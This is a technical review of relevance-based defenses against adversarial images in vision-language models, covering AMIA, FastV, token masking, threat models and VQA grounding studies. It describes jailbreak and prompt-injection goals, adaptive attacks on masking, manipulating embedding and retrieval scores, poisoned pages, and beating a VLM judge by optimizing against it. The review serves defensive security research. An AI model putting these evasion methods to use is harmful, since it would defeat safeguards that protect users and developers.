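# Prompt–image relevance scores as a defense against adversarial images

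## How a model scores image regions, and what a security primitive must guarantee

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and operate software from screenshots. An attacker can alter an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misdescribes the scene, follows instructions the user never gave, or produces content its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers call such an image an adversarial image.

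Some defenses try to remove the harmful part of the image. They give each region a relevance score, a number that estimates how much the region matters to the user's prompt, and discard the regions that score low. If the user asks about a road sign, the defense can discard the sky, which may also remove the attack. Engineers use similar scores to reduce the computation a model needs. Relying on the score for defense is a problem because it depends on the pixels, and the attacker controls some or all of them.

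### From pixels to visual tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts, which *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector. A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, producing visual tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens in a single sequence with the text tokens, which are vectors that represent pieces of the prompt.

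LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides each image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, which become 576 visual tokens. At 672 by 672 pixels, the count rises to 2,304. According to Shao and colleagues, visual and audio tokens make up more than 80% of the sequence in most reasoning tasks. Researchers want to discard some of these tokens because the computation needed to process a sequence grows faster than its length.

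A visual token corresponds only loosely to its patch. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for one patch also contains information from others. Many newer models, including the Qwen2 and InternVL series, also merge each two-by-two block of vectors into one token. Defenses that mask patches often divide the image into much larger pieces than the encoder does, sometimes only 16 for the whole image.

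### How text tokens attend to visual tokens

The language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, every token gathers information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. The layer computes a query vector $q_i$ for the token doing the gathering and a key vector $k_j$ for each token it can draw on. The attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

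where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Token $i$ then takes in a weighted average of what the other tokens carry. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image usually precedes the prompt, so text tokens attend to visual tokens but not the reverse. These text-to-image attention weights connect the prompt to the image, so they look like a ready-made measure of relevance.

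### Two relevance scores

The simpler score compares embeddings, vectors that an encoder produces so that related inputs lie close together. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $v_i$ a patch and $T$ the prompt, the score is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s_i = \frac{\phi(v_i) \cdot \phi(T)}{\|\phi(v_i)\| \, \|\phi(T)\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to defend against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It takes the embeddings from a separate retrieval model. *Less is More* (2024) uses the same measure to reduce computation, with embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images near matching captions.

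The second score reads the attention weights of the language model itself. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, slightly simplified, the score of visual token $j$ at a given layer is its mean attention from a set $R$ of reference text tokens:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} a_{i,j}$$

Methods differ in what they put in $R$. The choice that takes the least compute is the final text token, which can draw on the whole prompt before it. *Bifocal* (2026) describes this token as a proxy for the full instruction and notes that later methods combine several text tokens. *RTPrune* (2026) explains that SparseVLM first selects the text tokens most related to the image and uses only those. According to *E2S-Pruner* (2026), conventional methods also merge scores across heads and layers into one number per visual token.

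Both scores are proxies, because a user wants to keep the evidence for the right answer and neither formula includes the answer. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) points out that pruning methods implicitly treat attention as a proxy for semantic relevance. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) found that attention inside the language model did not effectively identify the important visual tokens. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, also attract heavy attention while carrying little content.

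### Keeping the top k

Once every token has a score, the usual rule is to keep the $k$ highest and drop the rest. Suppose a street photograph yields six visual tokens, the user asks "Is the shop open?", and the method averages attention from the words "shop" and "open". With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| Region | From "shop" | From "open" | Mean | Kept if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
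| Shop name | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.120 | yes |
| Door with a "closed" notice | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.070 | yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.040 | yes |
| Parked car | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 | no |
| Road | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | no |
| Sky | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | no |

The columns sum to less than one because the two words also attend to other text. The rule works here because it keeps the notice on the door, but it selects regions by rank alone. If an attacker alters the car and the road so that each scores 0.08, the top three become the shop name, the car and the road, and the rule drops the door even though nobody changed its pixels.

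*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastV, the standard version of this rule. The model runs normally up to layer $K$, where FastV ranks the visual tokens by attention and removes the lowest $R$ percent. The remaining layers run on the tokens that are left. With $K = 2$ and $R = 50\%$, this saves about 45% of the arithmetic, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model averaged 73.6 on four benchmarks both with and without the pruning. More aggressive pruning lowers accuracy. When FastV removed 90% of the visual tokens after layer 2, the smaller model's average fell from 69.8 to 55.2.

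Descriptions of the score FastV uses differ. Chen and colleagues average the attention a visual token receives from all other tokens, whereas *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* describes FastV as using attention from the final text token. Only the second is strictly text-guided pruning, which removes the visual tokens that score lowest for relevance to the prompt.

Good accuracy after pruning is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because random pruning does almost as well. When Chen and colleagues dropped half the visual tokens at random, the model scored 78.2 on the question-answering benchmark A-OKVQA and 68.3 on the captioning benchmark Flickr30k, compared with 78.4 and 70 when they used the attention ranking. Images are so redundant that almost any half of the tokens is enough. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore does little to show whether the score would find a small piece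 of decisive evidence, let alone a small piece of hostile content.

Both the scores and the models have improved since. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) call LLaVA an older architecture and test on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They used about half an hour of GPU time per image to search for a good subset of tokens, guided by questions that a frontier model had written about the image. In one comparison where 20% of the tokens were kept, the best existing selector preserved 83.5% of full performance, while the searched subsets preserved 91.4%, even after the researchers removed generated questions that overlapped with the test. The searched subsets also outperformed methods that select tokens using the test question itself. Current selectors therefore discard useful evidence that a better selection would keep, even without an attacker.

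### Two opposite rules for removal

AMIA follows the relevance logic: it cuts the image into 16 patches and blacks out the three least similar to the prompt. Gradient Token Masking, from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, removes tokens from the other end of a different ranking. It sets to zero the visual tokens with the most influence on the output, measured as

$$s_j = \left\| \nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \right\|_2$$

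Here $e_j$ is a visual token and $h_1$ is the vector in the model's last hidden layer from which it predicts the first word of its reply. The gradient measures how much a small change in the token would change the length of that vector.

AMIA keeps a region that is both relevant to the prompt and influential on the output, whereas Gradient Token Masking removes it. AMIA removes the least relevant patches, which helps if the attack depends on background unrelated to the prompt. Gradient Token Masking removes the most influential tokens, which helps if the attack works through a few tokens that drive the reply. An attacker could try to evade AMIA by making hostile content resemble the prompt, or Gradient Token Masking by spreading the attack's influence thinly or making the legitimate evidence look more influential than the attack.

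The protection also depends on when a region is removed. If a defense blacks out pixels before the vision encoder runs, their content never enters the model. If it zeroes a visual token after the encoder, neighbouring tokens keep whatever they have already absorbed from it. FastV removes tokens later still, after the text tokens have attended to all of them for $K$ layers. Some of the removed tokens' information therefore survives, which is an advantage when the goal is to save computation, but in a defense it means that a discarded region can still affect the answer.

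### The threat model

A claim that a defense works has no definite meaning without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can do. For relevance-based removal, the threat model must specify what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and who writes the prompt.

The most studied change is a bounded perturbation, in which the attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the image with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is a small limit on the size of $\delta$, and $p$ sets how to measure that size. Under the common choice $p = \infty$, a limit of 16/255 lets every colour value move by up to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The change is faint but can cover the whole image, so the attacker can alter every region's score at once.

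A patch attack does the reverse, changing pixels by any amount but only within one area. The rest of the image stays intact, but its scores may change because raising one region's attention weight lowers the others and the encoder mixes information between regions. An attacker may also put visible text in the scene, such as an instruction on a poster, which requires no optimization or concealment. The loosest assumption is that the attacker supplies the entire image. There may then be no clean original, in which case a guarantee that the answer will match the one for the clean image is meaningless.

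*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses the standard three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can optimize the image directly. A gray-box attacker has some of the model's components, often the vision encoder, because developers reuse public ones. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. Of the 65 works in the paper's main comparison, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access.

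An attacker who lacks the model's parameters may still know that the system discards low-scoring patches, and can test attacks on a copy of the published method. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and such attacks broke earlier saliency-based defenses for image classifiers. Testing a defense only on images made before it existed does not show whether it withstands adaptive attacks.

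A relevance score measures relevance to a prompt, so the protection it offers depends on who controls the prompt. When an honest user asks about an image from a web page or an email, the attacker controls the image but has to guess the prompt, which may be easy. *Localize and Neutralize* distinguishes images optimized for one known prompt from universal ones, which the attacker optimizes over a set of prompts so that they also work on unseen ones. In a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker and supplies both the image and the prompt, as in the threat model of *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The relevance score then offers little protection in principle. If the image shows a harmful list and the prompt asks the model to complete it, the harmful region is the most relevant one, and a defense with perfect relevance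 scores would keep it.

### Three things an attacker may want

In the street photograph, an attacker might want the model to answer that the shop is open. One way is to make the removal step discard the door's tokens, so that the model answers from the rest of the image. A model that processed every token might answer correctly, because this attack depends on the removal step.

Another attacker might put a poster in the shop window that instructs the model to recommend a certain website. This attacker succeeds if the poster is still in the input after the removal step and the model follows its instruction. A third attacker might want the model to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse, and succeeds if the model gives them, whichever regions remain.

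These goals correspond roughly to what Jain and colleagues call integrity attacks, control and injection attacks, and safety and jailbreak attacks. A single defense can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a filter that removes more of the image will remove more posters, but also more doors. Success rates are also hard to compare. *Localize and Neutralize* counts one injection attack as successful only when the output exactly matches a target string, but uses a language model to judge the replies for another.

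### Heuristic or primitive

Most papers on these defenses report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. Suppose a defense cuts this rate from 60% to 2% on a set of 1,000 adversarial images. The defense is useful and may be worth deploying, but 20 images still got through. An attacker who works out what those images have in common can send only images of that kind, so the average over the test set may understate how often a real attacker succeeds.

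A security primitive is a component whose stated guarantee holds for every input the threat model allows, so that other protections can rely on it. Write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for all the images an attacker can make from a clean image $x$, $\mathcal{T}$ for the prompts that may accompany them, $D$ for the defended system and $G$ for the promised property. The requirement is

$$G(D(x', T)) \text{ holds for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x) \text{ and every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

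A security primitive's guarantee can be narrow, for example that the model's answer will not change if the attacker alters a single square covering 2% of the image. It can also be probabilistic, provided the randomness comes from choices that the defender makes and the attacker cannot predict. A success rate measured on a particular set of attacks does not count as a guarantee.

A first guarantee for top-k selection would be that no permitted change to the image alters which tokens are kept. In the street example, the lowest score kept is 0.040 and the highest score dropped is 0.030. If no permitted change can move any score by as much as 0.005, half the gap, the same three tokens will always be kept. Someone would have to prove that bound for the actual network. Chen and colleagues do not offer one for FastV, which they built for speed, and Zhang and colleagues support AMIA with benchmark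 results. Even a proven bound would guarantee only which tokens are kept. An attacker could still change their contents, so a guarantee about the model's answer would need a further argument.

The distinction matters when engineers build one protection on top of another. For example, an assistant might be allowed to click a link only if it lies in a region the filter has kept. If the filter is a heuristic, an attacker who can raise a region's score can also decide where the assistant clicks.

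## AMIA: blacking out the patches least related to the prompt

AMIA defends against jailbreaks with automatic masking and intention analysis. The relevance score controls only the masking, while the intention analysis is a written instruction added to the prompt. Neither requires retraining the model, and Zhang and colleagues put the extra running time at about 14%.

### The procedure

AMIA divides the image into a four-by-four grid of patches. A retrieval model called VisRAG-Ret embeds the patches and the prompt, and AMIA blacks out the three lowest-scoring patches.

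According to the added instruction, some regions are black because they had little to do with the request. The model must first state the essential intention of the request in a concise sentence, with attention to safety, ethics and law, and then answer. It does both in one pass. Putting a harmful intention into words is meant to trigger the refusals that the underlying language model learned in training.

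AMIA always blacks out the three lowest-scoring of the 16 patches, because it uses only the ranking and has no threshold. An image with no irrelevant parts still loses three patches, and a perturbation that covers the whole image keeps 81% of its area. A hostile poster that fits inside one patch stays visible if any three other patches score lower. Making AMIA remove evidence is harder: to get the door with the "closed" notice blacked out in the street photograph, an attacker would need at least 13 of the other 15 patches to score higher.

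### VisRAG-Ret as a relevance scorer

VisRAG-Ret comes from document search. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *VisRAG*, built it to find the page that answers a question, using a picture of the page instead of extracted text. It runs the page or the question through a small vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 2.0, and averages the vectors $h_i$ in the last layer, giving later tokens more weight:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} j}$$

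Here $S$ is the number of tokens. Training moved each question's embedding toward the embedding of the page that answers it and away from those of other pages. The training set contained about 362,000 question–page pairs from charts, scientific figures, slides, infographics, industrial documents and PDFs from the web.

A patch of a photograph is a very different input from a page, and the prompts differ too. Yu and colleagues removed evaluation questions that make sense only beside a particular document, such as one asking where "the conference" took place, and kept between 4% and 26% of each set. People often ask such context-dependent questions about photographs. VisRAG-Ret's good retrieval results are therefore weak evidence that it ranks patches well for a prompt like "What is the man holding?"

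AMIA took the idea of scoring pieces of an image this way from *Retrieval-Augmented Perception* (2025), which aimed to improve accuracy and did not consider attackers. That method used VisRAG to select the relevant crops of high-resolution images and raised accuracy by 24% on average. It uses the model's confidence to choose how many crops to keep, because different tasks need different numbers, whereas AMIA always keeps 13.

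### Results on four jailbreak benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested AMIA on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on Qwen2-VL-7B, using four benchmarks. Two of these put the harmful content in the image as readable text. FigStep has 500 images of typed forbidden requests, and MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 queries with generated images that contain harmful keywords. The other two benchmarks use optimized images. AdvBench-constrain64 pairs 20 such images with 52 harmful requests for each model family. VisualAdv-HarmBench pairs images made under four perturbation limits with 200 requests, for a total of 800 queries.

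The comparison includes two simpler defenses. Self-Reminder adds text to the prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly. ECSO replaces the image with a caption so that the language model's safety training can apply to it. The figures are defense success rates, the percentage of attacks that fail.

| Model | Benchmark | No defense | Self-Reminder | ECSO | AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 23.1 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 43.3 |
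| | FigStep | 84.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 98.8 |
| | VisualAdv-HarmBench | 37.7 | 45.5 | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| | AdvBench-constrain64 | 83.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MM-SafetyBench | 27.0 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 50.6 |
| | FigStep | 76.2 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 99.0 |
| | VisualAdv-HarmBench | 40.4 | 46.4 | 69.5 | 89.5 |
| | AdvBench-constrain64 | 66.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 31.4 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 42.2 |
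| | FigStep | 72.0 | 98.2 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| | VisualAdv-HarmBench | 48.0 | 48.9 | 63.5 | 92.9 |
| | AdvBench-constrain64 | 38.8 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 100.0 |

AMIA raises average defense success across all twelve rows from 52.4% to 81.7%. It has the highest rate in every row except MM-SafetyBench on Qwen2-VL, where Self-Reminder reaches 46.8% and AMIA 42.2%. On every model, AMIA does worst on MM-SafetyBench, where about half the attacks still succeed even in the best case.

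The scoring may be part of the reason. On MM-SafetyBench, any reply that does not explicitly refuse counts as a successful attack. On the other three, ChatGPT grades each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and grades 1 to 3 count as a successful defense. A 100% score there can therefore include grade 3 replies, which may go along with the request and give no warning as long as their content is not glaringly inappropriate.

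The location of the harmful content may also matter. In one MM-SafetyBench example, the prompt asks for detailed steps to perform the activity named at the bottom of the image, which is tracking someone without permission. An accurate relevance score would mark that region as highly relevant, so AMIA would keep it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because FigStep also puts the request in the image and AMIA stops nearly all of those attacks.

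AMIA lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by only about two points on average across three general benchmarks. The two LLaVA models lose the most on AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, where each drops 3.3 points. The smaller LLaVA model loses no accuracy on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about photographs and objects.

### What the relevance score contributes

AMIA combines masking with an instruction, so the overall results do not show the effect of the relevance score. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and they also tried masking random patches instead of the least relevant ones.

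| Intention analysis | Patches blacked out | Defense success, VisualAdv-HarmBench | Accuracy, MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| No | Random | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| No | Least relevant | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Yes | None | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Yes | Random | 88.9% | 58.7% |
| Yes | Least relevant | 89.5% | 63.0% |

AMIA's ablation gives no good reason to think that choosing patches by relevance improves security. Random masking alone stops an extra 18.2% of the attacks, and choosing the patches by relevance adds 1.5 points to that, or 12 queries out of 800. With intention analysis, the difference shrinks to 0.6 points, about five queries. If the two masking runs were independent samples of 800, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points without intention analysis and 1.6 with it. The real uncertainty could be larger, because the 800 queries appear to reuse only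 four adversarial images.

Its effect on usefulness is clearer. Random masking lowers the MMVP score by five points, or 15 of the 300 questions, while relevance masking lowers it by five questions. With intention analysis on, the model answers 13 more questions correctly under relevance masking than under random masking. These differences are also small, but both favor relevance masking, and there is a plausible explanation. FastV could drop half the visual tokens at random with little harm because the remaining tokens were scattered over the whole image. An AMIA patch is a sixteenth of the image, so blacking out the wrong one can remove an entire object.

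Most of the security comes from the instruction, which alone raises defense success by 38.1 points. The instruction can lead the model to refuse even when it misunderstands the request. In one published example, the user asks for a lesson in illegally avoiding taxes. Qwen2-VL describes the intention as giving guidance on "avoiding illegal tax payments", then refuses because avoiding illegal tax payments is unethical and illegal, which makes little sense.

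Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of blacked-out patches. Defense success rose with the number and then levelled off. MMVP accuracy held steady up to three patches and fell at four, so they chose three. They made this choice using the same two benchmarks as in the ablation, which may slightly inflate the result. Changing the grid size while masking a similar share of the image made little difference.

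### No adaptive evaluation

The optimized images in these tests came from papers that predate AMIA. The AMIA paper, including its appendix, does not include an attack that takes the black patches or the added instruction into account. Zhang and colleagues published it in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and no later paper appears to report an attack on AMIA.

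This gap matters especially for the masking. Blacking out three random patches often broke the adversarial patterns, which suggests that they were fragile. Such fragility is common when an attacker optimizes an image for one exact input and the defender then changes that input. This result does not show that masking would stop an attacker who expected black patches.

AMIA's masks are also easy to predict. The choice of three patches depends only on the image, the prompt and a public retrieval model, so an attacker with a copy of the model can compute which patches will be blacked out. If the defender instead chose three of the 16 patches at random, there would be 560 possible masks. An attacker could still look for an image that works under most of them, but could not know which one the defender would use.

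### Raising an embedding score on purpose

An attacker may also want to change the ranking, for example to keep an adversarial patch in the image. Nobody seems to have tried this on AMIA, but researchers have attacked the same kind of score elsewhere.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) tried to move an image's embedding close to any text the attacker chose without visibly changing the image. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Its targets are now old; the main ones were ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two encoders that place images, text and sound in one embedding space. The researchers took 100 photographs, assigned each a random wrong label, and counted a success when the encoder placed the altered photograph closer to that label than to any other.

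With white-box access, the attack succeeded on 93% of images for ImageBind and 90% for AudioCLIP when each colour value could change by at most one step out of 255. At 16 steps it succeeded every time. The similarity scores matter more for a filter that ranks by relevance. In ImageBind, an ordinary photograph and its correct label had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, while an altered photograph and its false label reached 0.96. A filter that used these scores to choose what to keep would rank the false match far above the correct one.

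Attackers with less access did less well, though still well enough to matter:

- Images optimized on two public CLIP models fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%. The AudioCLIP figure is for a partly trained version that stays close to CLIP, and the attack did not carry over to the fully trained one.
- An attacker who could only submit images and read the resulting embeddings succeeded on 98% of images for ImageBind, after about 19,000 queries per image, and on all of them for AudioCLIP.
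- Against Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose internals are secret, queries alone succeeded 30% of the time. Starting from images optimized on public models raised this to 42%, at a cost of about $108 per 100 images.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues then tried a simple defense, JPEG compression of each image before encoding. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When they optimized the attack to account for compression, its success rate against the defended encoders returned to 88% and 94%, respectively. AMIA's black patches resemble JPEG compression in that both disrupt adversarial patterns that were made without anticipating them. The JPEG result is the best available hint of how AMIA's masking might perform against an attack adapted to it, though it comes from a different task and different models.

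Defenses have improved since. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that redraws the image several times with a generative model and combines the outcomes. On ImageBind, this brought the attack's success rate close to zero. JPEG compression also looked strong before anyone optimized against it, so the redrawing defense should be judged by its results against an attacker who knows about it. The underlying weakness remains, and in March 2026 Jain and colleagues still described the shared embedding space as a critical vulnerability of multimodal models.

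### Poisoned pages in visual document retrieval

ImageBind is a poor stand-in for VisRAG-Ret, which contains a full language model. Closer evidence comes from attacks on document search. In a visual retrieval system, an encoder compares the user's question with pictures of pages, just as AMIA compares the prompt with image patches. The system then passes the best matches to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. An attacker "poisons" the system by planting a page that scores high for questions it should not match.

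In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two such encoders with white-box access. DSE gives each page a single vector, as VisRAG-Ret does, while ColPali gives each page many. The researchers chose 100 pages that ranked around 1.2 millionth for the test questions and altered each to rank first for a group of ten known, related questions. All 3,000 attempts succeeded on both encoders. These alterations could be plainly visible. The researchers tried subtler changes on one page, which still reached the top five for every target question.

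The attack was less effective on questions the attacker had not seen. After optimization on about 30,000 training questions, one altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of new questions with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali, but it ranked first for only 12% and 10%. When the researchers moved a page to collections of other kinds of documents, the share of questions poisoned ranged from 69% on one collection to almost none on others, including a French one.

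A jailbreak through AMIA would need more than a high score, because the image must also change what the model writes. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested whether one image could do both. They planted it in a collection of 1,000 pages and wanted the system to retrieve it and give an answer they had chosen. In optimized images, each colour value could differ from the original by at most eight steps out of 255. The table shows how often the planted image ranked first. Where it gives a range, the range covers tests with three different answering models.

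| Encoder | One known question, white-box | One known question, optimized on other models | One known question, page drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any question, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L (older) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The figures for one known question rest on five starting images for each combination of models, so 60% means three out of five. Even so, the newer encoders were clearly harder to attack than CLIP-L. One image could rank first for nearly every question on CLIP-L, but on ColPali and GME, no image optimized for all questions at once ranked first for any question. Images optimized only on other encoders never ranked first on any of the three. Optimizing images to rank first also weakened their control over the answer. With ColPali as the encoder, the answers matched the attacker's text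 less closely than with CLIP-L.

The attack in the Gemini column needs no access to the encoder and no optimization. The attacker asks an image generator for a page that suits the question, and the encoder picks up the words on it. These pages ranked well but were worse at controlling the model's answer. For AMIA, this means that an attacker could keep a hostile sign in the picture by writing words related to the prompt on it, even when the scorer works as designed.

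Shereen and colleagues also tested a defense in which a vision-language model, acting as judge, rated whether the retrieved image was relevant to the question. Against attacks that did not account for the judge, two of the three judge models gave the planted images average ratings of 0.00 and 0.01 out of 1, which would have caught nearly all of them. When the attacker had a copy of the judge and included it in the optimization, those averages rose to 0.87 and 1.00, and the defense failed. An image that fooled one judge did not fool the others. Of the tests in this group of papers, this one comes closest to an adaptive test of a relevance filter.

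*MM-PoisonRAG* (2026) reports success rates of up to 56% for attackers with restricted access, and its attacks transfer across four retrievers without further optimization. The zeros in the table are still the better guide to transfer against AMIA, which scores only pixels. The collections *MM-PoisonRAG* attacks store each image with a text, and as Shereen and colleagues point out, an attacker can simply copy the question into that text. *Vis-Poison* (2026) adds the requirement that the planted image look natural enough to pass fact-checking and forgery detection.

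### How this bears on AMIA

None of these papers tested VisRAG-Ret or AMIA. It is still unknown whether an attacker can control which patches AMIA keeps, but the conditions favour the attacker. VisRAG-Ret is public, so anyone attacking a system that uses it unchanged has white-box access. In a jailbreak the attacker also writes the prompt, so the relevant results are those for known questions, where the attacks were strongest. A hostile patch has to outrank only three others, while a planted page had to outrank a thousand or more. AMIA also scores each patch separately, so changing one patch doesn't affect the other scores.

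Other conditions favour the defender. A patch gives an attacker far fewer pixels to alter than a page does. Those pixels would have to keep the patch's relevance score high and also jailbreak the model, while AMIA blacks out three patches and instructs the model to state the request's intention. A defender could also train a private scorer, which should block attacks optimized on public scorers, but not a sign in the image whose words match the prompt.

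In the ablation, the choice of patches hardly affected security, so a jailbreaker may have little reason to attack the score. The score's measured benefit is that it preserves accuracy on clean images, and nobody has measured that benefit when an attacker is manipulating the ranking. On the published figures, a defender who kept the intention analysis and masked patches at random would lose 0.6 points of defense success and 4.3 points of MMVP accuracy, but the attacker could not compute the mask in advance.

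## Do visual question answering models use the regions they point to?

Choosing patches by relevance helped AMIA preserve accuracy on clean images. A relevance filter can offer that benefit in general only if the regions it scores as relevant are the ones the answer depends on. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2016 in models that answer questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA). The early models were much smaller than current ones and usually chose answers from a fixed list, so the older results need checking against newer work.

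This research distinguishes between plausible and faithful relevance maps. A plausible map highlights what a person would point to, and a faithful map reflects what determined the model's output. A filter needs a map that is both, because it may delete the evidence if the map is implausible, and it keeps evidence that has no effect on the answer if the map is plausible but unfaithful.

### Human attention and model attention

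In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) recorded which parts of an image people need to answer a question about it. They showed each participant a blurred image, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much of the image as someone else would need to answer. This produced maps of the sharpened regions for almost 60,000 image–question pairs. Other people scored 78.7% when answering from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions held nearly everything a person needed.

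The researchers compared these human maps with the attention maps of VQA models, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Two people's maps correlated at 0.62. The best model's maps correlated with the human maps at only 0.26, below the 0.50 of a program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer. That program benefited from a bias toward the centre of the image. When the researchers dropped the human maps that favoured the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best VQA model's to 0.11, which suggests that the model's attention carried some information about the question, but not much.

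A low correlation with human maps makes a model's attention implausible, but it doesn't show whether the attention is faithful, because a model might answer from regions that people would not use. Das and colleagues noted no clear way to define the necessary region of an image. People can often still answer correctly when random pixels are blacked out.

### Training models toward human-marked regions

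Researchers wanted better grounding because VQA models could often answer from the question alone. In one training set, the answer to about 40% of the questions beginning "what sport" was "tennis". The VQA-CP v2 dataset tests for this problem by using different common answers in its training and test sets. UpDn, a standard model of the time that attends to detected objects, scored about 63% on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset and 40% on VQA-CP v2.

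In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues introduced HINT, which trains a model to be sensitive to the regions people marked. It first computes the importance of each region $r$ to the correct answer:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_i^r}$$

Here $o$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $P_i^r$ is the $i$-th feature of the region. HINT then finds the set $S$ of all pairs of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, and minimizes

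$$L = \sum_{(r',r) \in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the attention weights to match the human maps, which left accuracy at 39.4%. To find out why, they masked each region and measured how much the score for the model's answer changed. The ranking of regions by this effect correlated at only 0.10 with the ranking by attention, but at 0.48 with the ranking by gradient. A region could therefore receive a lot of attention in UpDn and barely affect the answer. The result bears on a wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output.

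A model can also be sensitive to the right region and still answer wrongly. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a man eating a banana. The baseline model answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, and the banana is the region that most influences this wrong answer. Their method, SCR, strengthens the key object's influence on the correct answer. It then penalizes wrong answers that rank above the correct one if they are more sensitive to that object.

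Before this training, the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was on 35.5% of all test questions. After training, the share fell to 19.6%, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2 reached 49.5%. Accuracy was still 48.5% when Wu and Mooney replaced the human explanations with objects named in the question and answer.

### The same gains from irrelevant and random regions

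Both methods seemed to work because they directed the model to the right evidence. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that explanation by directing the model to the wrong evidence. In one version they replaced each human importance score $s$ with $1 - s$, which made the most important regions the least important. In another they drew the scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, averaged over five runs. UpDn without either method scored 40.1%.

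| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no significant difference. The human-marked version and each substitute were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

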